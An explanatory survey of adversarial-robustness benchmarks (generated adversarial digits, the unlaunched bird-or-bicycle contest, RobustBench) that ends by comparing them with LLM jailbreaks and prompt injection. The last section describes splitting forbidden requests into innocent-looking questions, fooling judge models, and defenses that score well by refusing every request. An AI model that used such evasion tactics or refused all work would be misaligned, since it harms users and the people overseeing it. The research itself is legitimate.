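- The numbers stay close to a random starting point, which keeps the pictures varied.
- A separate classifier, trained along with the generator, still recognizes the digit the attacker asked for.

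Song and colleagues paid five people to label each resulting image and took the majority answer. On real MNIST digits, the majority answer was correct 99.6% of the time. An attack succeeded when the majority chose the intended digit and the classifier predicted a different one.

Against an MNIST network trained by the MIT method, 85.2% of the generated pictures succeeded. The best attack cited from the public board, which stayed within the radius of 0.3, succeeded on 10.4%. The generated digits were also tested against two classifiers with mathematical proofs of robustness at a radius of 0.1. The proofs capped the success of any attack inside that radius at 35.0% and 5.8%, while the generated digits succeeded 86.6% and 88.8% of the time, respectively. The proofs remained correct because they cover only small changes to existing images, and the generated digits were new.

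When people had to choose between a generated digit and a real one, they spotted the generated one 76.8% of the time for the first of the two proven classifiers, compared with 50% for guessing. PGD images were much easier to spot, at 92.9%, when the attack's radius was raised until it fooled that classifier equally often. The contest's unanimity rule would also have been stricter than the majority vote Song and colleagues used.

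Digits made to fool the MIT-style network mostly failed to fool other networks. An ordinary network of the same design labeled 95.1% of them correctly. An attacker therefore had to target a particular model, and no one did this with generated pictures against the warm-up's defenders.

One defense against such an attack is to train the classifier on the generated pictures. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, tested that defense with an attack that changes the generator itself. They first trained a generator to make realistic digits, then continued its training with an extra reward whenever the target classifier mislabeled one. The changes that fooled the classifier tended to make the digits less realistic, so they shrank the reward once the classifier was wrong enough about a picture and left it out of some training steps.

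Human judges confirmed that 80% of the images made to attack a classifier with proven robustness to small changes showed the intended digit, though the classifier labeled them as something else. For an ordinary classifier, the figure was 90%.

They then added 80,000 generated digits to the classifier's training set and trained it until it labeled almost all of them correctly. This would have completed the defense under the warm-up's terms. But when they tuned the generator again, this time against the improved classifier, more than 80% of its new digits fooled the classifier. After 30 rounds of retraining the classifier and retuning the generator, the generator could still fool the classifier.

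Dunn and colleagues also adapted a published generator for ImageNet photographs. After fewer than 40 training steps, it fooled an ordinary classifier more than 99% of the time. This is weaker evidence because they did not pay people to label the photographs, and image quality dropped sharply when they aimed for a specific wrong label.

Attackers can also fool classifiers by changing an image's colors. *Natural Color Fool* (2022) describes an attack that recolors photographs using realistic colors. Its pictures fooled one ImageNet classifier 60.1% of the time. That classifier was built to filter out adversarial noise, but recoloring adds little of the fine-grained noise that such filters remove.

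None of these groups attacked a bird-or-bicycle model, so how well LLR_ADV_TRAIN would have resisted them is unknown.

### The contest that did not open

By April 2020 the organizers had reported on the project page that Qin's team claimed to have solved the warm-up. They were verifying the entry with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. Ecosyste.ms' *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* preserves this status note.

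Brown and colleagues do not appear to have announced a verdict or a launch afterwards. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change to their code as September 17, 2020. A second index, which updated its entry for the repository in December 2025, lists the same date.

Verification had been under way for four months when the note was written, a long time given that the model was open source and the organizers could run the attacks themselves. They may have been checking whether the entry was a more elaborate version of their own sham, but the note gives no details.

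### Why so few people entered

The organizers have not published an explanation for why there were so few entries, so any explanation has to be inferred from the rules and the dates.

The warm-up offered no money; Brown and Olsson promised prizes only for the later two-sided contest. A well-funded rival competition, which Zhang's group won, was running at the same time. The tentative timetable in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Untargeted Attack Track* (2018) lists it as open from June 25 to November 1, 2018, overlapping the warm-up's first seven weeks. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* mention prizes, for which Google Brain employees were ineligible. Money probably mattered, but it cannot explain why only one more name reached the top of the board the following year, after the rival had closed.

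The rules also excluded attackers, who had made nearly every outside entry on the MIT and TRADES boards. One person can build an attack on a published model in spare time, but the warm-up accepted only defenses. An entrant had to train a robust classifier on an unfamiliar dataset, and a good score there could not be compared with anything in the published literature. Any estimate of how many attackers would have entered is a guess, though the twelve outside attacks on the MIT group's white-box MNIST board give it some basis.

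Training a robust classifier on photographs also took a lot of computing. Qin and colleagues' fast method still used 128 TPU cores for 7 hours on ImageNet, and a university group with a few graphics processors would have needed far longer. The bird-or-bicycle task was smaller than ImageNet, so these figures overstate the computing needed to enter. Still, a heavy computing requirement is consistent with the fact that both outside teams on the board had already developed their own robust training methods and had less left to build.

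People knew about the project, and more than 300 users had starred its repository by 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. Some may have lost interest after reading the proposal, in which Brown and colleagues warned that uninteresting defenses could do well in the warm-up and included code for one.

Staff changes are more likely to have affected the launch than the turnout. The repository moved at some point from Google's account to that of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — Adversarial Robustness Research*, a copy of a grant record, names Catherine Olsson as the Open Philanthropy investigator for a grant dated August 2021. Olsson was one of the two people who announced the challenge, and if she had left Google by then, she was no longer on the team that started it. But the grant came more than a year after the organizers wrote that they were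 preparing to launch, so it does not show who was still working on the contest in 2020.

The organizers may also have doubted that any defense would last 90 days, since in 2020 the best networks still misclassified about half of CIFAR-10 images when attackers made small pixel changes. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which the organizer Nicholas Carlini co-wrote, describes progress as slow even on "toy" problems such as these. Attackers who had the weights and could choose any picture would probably have broken LLR_ADV_TRAIN within days of its staking, but they never got the chance to try.

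## 2020 to 2026: automated leaderboards and newer open invitations

The MIT and TRADES boards each tested one network per dataset and depended on outsiders to submit new attacks. Most other defenses never got that attention. An earlier website, RobustML, collected defenders' claims for volunteers to check, but too few did. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes a leaderboard that started in 2020. Defenders submit their models, and the organizers instead run the attacks, using AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

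The organizers, mostly from Tübingen, EPFL and Princeton, also worried that researchers had attacked the same few networks too often. The best attack on the MIT group's CIFAR-10 network beat the second best by only 0.03 percentage points, or three test images, and some new attacks may have worked well only on that network. RobustBench gave attackers a much wider choice of networks. By 2021 it had more than 120 evaluations, and anyone could download over 80 of the models.

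A new entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network, which the organizers can keep private. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the defenders' reported results. Defenders who do not share the network can still get a temporary listing, but the organizers mark it as unverified and may remove it.

### Which models may enter

AutoAttack relies heavily on gradients, so RobustBench excludes models that would make gradients useless without being robust. A model must meet three conditions:

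- **Its gradients are generally not zero.** A model that rounds its input to a few values gives a gradient attack nothing to follow. Attackers can get around the rounding, but they have to do it differently for each defense.
- **It gives the same output every time.** If a model adds random noise, an image may get the right label on one run and the wrong label on the next, so even the meaning of robust accuracy changes.
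- **It does not solve an optimization problem while classifying.** Computing gradients through such a search is slow or impractical, and attackers usually need a hand-made loss.

The three-line sham defense from the bird-or-bicycle warm-up would fail the first two conditions because it rounds its output and adds noise. Croce and colleagues cite it as an example of what they want to exclude.

The conditions also exclude some legitimate defenses, such as those that use random noise, which can help prove that a model is robust. The organizers acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to accepting every kind of defense. They promised to relax the rules if someone found a standard way to test the excluded models.

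### The warning flag

The conditions do not exclude every problematic network. Square Attack lowered the accuracy of one eligible network, which used the k-winners-take-all defense, by more than 10 points after the gradient attacks had finished, a sign of gradient masking.

The organizers turned this observation into an automatic check. AutoAttack now issues a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the level the gradient attacks reached, which is more than 20 extra errors on 10,000 test images. The organizers then mark the score as potentially unreliable, attack the model further themselves and ask others to do the same.

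Outsiders can also submit a stronger attack on any RobustBench model through the project's code page. RobustBench treats such adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack, partly because defenders might otherwise design models that resist only AutoAttack's four attacks. Each entry therefore has two scores, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy any attack has reached.

### Where further attacks lowered a score

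On April 2, 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table for radius 8 listed 98 defended networks. Attacks other than AutoAttack had lowered the scores of 16 of them. For 12 of these, the defenders had run the extra attack themselves, and it lowered accuracy by at most 0.37 points. Eleven of those 12 networks came from three papers whose evaluations added the MultiTargeted attack to AutoAttack.

The other four fell much further:

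| Network | AutoAttack | Lowest known | Drop in points | Lowest known for the network it builds on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 leader | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 | |

Croce and colleagues ran the attack on the k-winners-take-all network themselves, mainly by starting Square Attack from 30 random points instead of one. Tramèr and colleagues reported 0.16% for this defense, but on a different network. The leaderboard lists the attacks on the other three but not who ran them.

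The first three networks in the table add a component to a network that someone else had already trained to be robust. Under AutoAttack, the additions seemed to raise accuracy by 1.0 to 4.7 points. Under the stronger attacks, all three scored 0.6 to 2.4 points below the networks they were built on. All these scores are upper bounds, so the additions may not have weakened the networks, but there is no longer evidence that they helped. Tramèr and colleagues had seen the same thing in 2020 with defenses that combined adversarial training with another idea.

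The attack on the Neural ODE network was partly a transfer attack, the kind that the MIT group's first leaderboards relied on. The attacker used the original network, which has ordinary gradients, to make adversarial images, and many of them also fooled the modified network.

MeanSparse is a harder case because its developers had tried to attack it properly. The method replaces values inside a trained network with their average when they are already close to it, so small changes have no effect. This also flattens the gradient at those points. *MeanSparse* (2024) uses an adaptive version of PGD that penalizes changes to the affected values. This attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but the method's strongest setting still raised a small network's accuracy under it from 51.56% to 55.26%. Auto-PGD, combined with the smooth approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used in 2018, later removed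 the gain on the larger networks.

The warning flag appears to be on the Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all networks but not on either MeanSparse network, so a model can lose three points without triggering it. The flag compares the four attacks only with each other, and all four can fail on the same images.

For the other 82 networks, AutoAttack's score is still the lowest known. As on the MIT boards, an unchanged score may mean that many people failed to lower it or that nobody tried.

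### From 44% to 74%

RobustBench ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any attack has reduced them to. On that measure, the best CIFAR-10 network on April 2, 2026 kept 73.71% accuracy on the 10,000 test images at radius 8, compared with 44.04% for the MIT group's 2017 network. The newer network was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 93.68% compared with 87.14%.

| Year | Main change | Unaltered | Under attack |
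|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training, MIT group | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabeled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

(The TRADES network faced a slightly smaller radius of 7.9.) The basic method hardly changed in seven years. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues still trained their 2024 network on PGD images with the TRADES loss, using 10 PGD steps per update (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*). Most of the later gains came with more training images and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team used an image generator to produce 6,000 times as many.

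Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher score in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, published at a 2025 conference. They trained a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and learns how they relate. It had 95.76% accuracy on unaltered images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. They ran AutoAttack themselves, and RobustBench did not list the network in April 2026. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes through the data. A larger one reached 72.17% after the same number of passes, and the smaller one reached 72.52% after 6,000. The 74.97% result came from training a larger transformer for 10,000 passes.

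RobustBench had stopped growing, at least on this task. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted the same 98 networks in July 2026, the newest from 2024. Bunzel ranked networks by their AutoAttack score and so named MeanSparse the most robust, with 75.28%. But the leaderboard had already recorded the attack that put MeanSparse below the 73.71% network, so the AutoAttack column alone gives the wrong leader.

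Bunzel studied how much accuracy robust networks give up on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8, the 98 robust networks averaged 87.49%, which was 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The gap to the best ordinary classifier was smaller for the ten most robust networks, at 5.9 points.

### What limits further gains

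Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results, in the style of the scaling laws that developers use to plan language models:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Adding weights shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. If α were 0.5, for example, a network four times as large would halve the first term. Neither change reduces E, so the loss can't fall below E.

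For perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. The team's best network had used a little over 10²¹, roughly a billion times less. This long extrapolation is uncertain and assumes the same family of networks and the same training method. Wu and colleagues' result suggests that a different design can at least change the relation between computation and accuracy.

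The team also ran a small human study on pictures that AutoAttack had made to fool their best network. People agreed with the official label on about 90% of the attacked data. The attack had changed the rest so much that the label no longer fitted, even though no pixel value had moved by more than 8. For example, one altered horse no longer looked like a horse to the judges.

Tramèr and colleagues had found the same problem on MNIST and predicted that it would appear on other tasks once networks became robust enough. Attacks on an ordinary network usually add what looks like faint noise, but attacks on a robust one must change features that people also use. If about 10% of all test images are changed so much that their original labels no longer fit, they could account for up to 1,000 of the 2,629 errors that the leading network makes under attack. A network that classified images exactly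 as people do would then score about 90%, so the remaining gap is nearer 16 points than 26. The study was small, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for why the gap remains. They studied how many independent directions of variation exist among all the images that a network gives a particular label with more than 90% confidence. They sampled these images by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident.

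One of their measures is the participation ratio. It takes the variance λ of the images along each independent direction and computes

(sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

If images vary equally in two directions and not at all in a third, the ratio is (1 + 1 + 0)² / (1 + 1 + 0) = 2. The ratio is about 10 for real CIFAR-10 photographs of one class, and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the images that an ordinary network confidently puts in one class. The network's set fills nearly the whole space, so an image of anything else lies close to it.

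They made this precise for a simplified case, in which the set is a smooth ellipsoid placed at random. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 when the ellipsoid has few dimensions to about 50 when it has all 3,072. But changing every pixel value by 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a squared distance of only about 3. The simplified case therefore shows the direction of the effect but does not account for attacks as small as those on the leaderboard.

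Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 real networks and found that the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions. Their explanation predicts this, although adversarial training might lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. Even the most robust networks confidently accepted a far wider range of images than people would, and only the few classes with the lowest dimension began to match human perception.

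The leaderboard also contains a network whose upper bound on accuracy is almost exact. A mathematical proof guarantees at least 32.24% accuracy at radius 8, and AutoAttack reduces accuracy to 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. However, the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

### Pictures outside the ball

RobustBench's adversarial boards still restrict attacks by L-infinity or Euclidean distance, a limit that the bird-or-bicycle contest was meant to remove. Separate boards test common corruptions such as blur, with no attacker choosing the worst case. Croce and colleagues state that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. In 2021 they listed patches, worst-case corruptions and changes unseen in training as possible additions.

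Their tests of the downloaded networks are relevant to the contest's central difficulty, abstaining on unfamiliar pictures while answering on ordinary ones. They gave CIFAR-10 networks pictures from three other collections, including house numbers and textures, and checked whether lower confidence distinguished these from familiar pictures. Networks trained against L-infinity attacks were generally worse at this than ordinary networks, so training for small changes may have made the contest harder. A network trained to be unsure about unfamiliar pictures did better than ordinary ones, though this was under the Euclidean limit.

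Salvatore and colleagues' generated pictures are a more direct test, because they start from noise and can be changed without limit. The networks labeled the results with over 90% confidence, although people did not see the named objects in them. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, behaved in the same way. Ordinary photographs typically get a similarity score of about 0.3 with a short description such as "an image of a cat", but the team could produce images that scored 0.6 with a chosen phrase, and could do so as easily for a meaningless string of letters.

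These pictures would not have counted as attacks under the 2018 rules, but they show that high confidence is a poor sign that a picture contains anything. This matters for any defense that uses confidence to decide when to abstain.

### Carrying the format over to language models

Much of this research has since moved from image classifiers to language models. Attackers try to make a model produce content that its safeguards should block (a jailbreak) or follow instructions hidden in an email or web page that it reads (a prompt injection). Rando and colleagues argue that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the image problems, which are still unsolved. The 2026 conference version of their paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

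The comparison below sets their account beside the MIT challenges.

| | MIT challenges | Attacks on language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by at most a fixed amount | Send almost any text, over many turns; in some studies, retrain the model |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Harmful output, which has no formal definition |
| Who decides | A public script | People, or another language model |
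| What attackers can inspect | Public code, and later the weights | Often only a service that the company can change without notice |
| How people find the strongest attacks | Automatic search along gradients | Often by hand, by human experts |

The bird-or-bicycle contest already had no limit on inputs and used human judges instead of an automatic one. Their job was still easy, because they only had to agree on what a picture showed, and the model's answer was one word. With a language model, someone has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to tell whether dangerous-looking instructions would work.

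Scoring with a second language model as the judge is cheap, but the judge makes mistakes. Some judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. Attackers can also fool the judge. A defense that filters answers with a similar model may get a nearly perfect score because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers.

A chatbot's defenders can also win by making it refuse every request. The 2018 contest prevented this by setting a minimum coverage, but no single test set includes everything people ask a chatbot to do, so any minimum would leave out some uses.

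A closed model's score is harder to tie to a specific version of the model. The MIT group published a digest of its network, so it couldn't quietly swap the network, but a company can change a hosted model after each successful attack. If an attack stops working, the company may have blocked only that attack, and outsiders can't rerun old tests on the old version.

The loss of automatic search may be the most serious difference for defenders. The MIT group could train against PGD, a strong attack that a program could repeat millions of times. Text comes in separate words, so gradients are much less useful for finding attacks, and automatic methods often do worse than skilled people. Defenders end up training against attacks they already know about, which is also why the MIT group's FGSM-trained network was vulnerable to PGD.

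Prompt injection comes closest to the old format because a program can check whether an attack succeeded, for example whether the model sent an email without permission. But the attacker can still write anything, and a realistic test needs a working assistant with tools and accounts, which takes a lot of effort to build.

Rando and colleagues also discuss several objections. One is that blocking jailbreaks may be easier than classifying images, because the right label depends on the image, while a model should never explain how to build a bomb. They reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into questions that each look innocent. Another objection is that newer models are noticeably harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but most models still fail against the strongest ones, and a standing challenge measures the worst case.

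A third objection is that the work has become harder because researchers have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. Rando and colleagues agree that showing a real system's weakness is useful even when nobody can measure harm exactly. For scientific progress, though, they want narrow problems with clear rules, like those the L-infinity ball once provided. One candidate is a jailbreak in which the attacker may add only a prefix of fixed length. This would restore a limit that a script can check, but people would still have to agree on which answers count as harmful.
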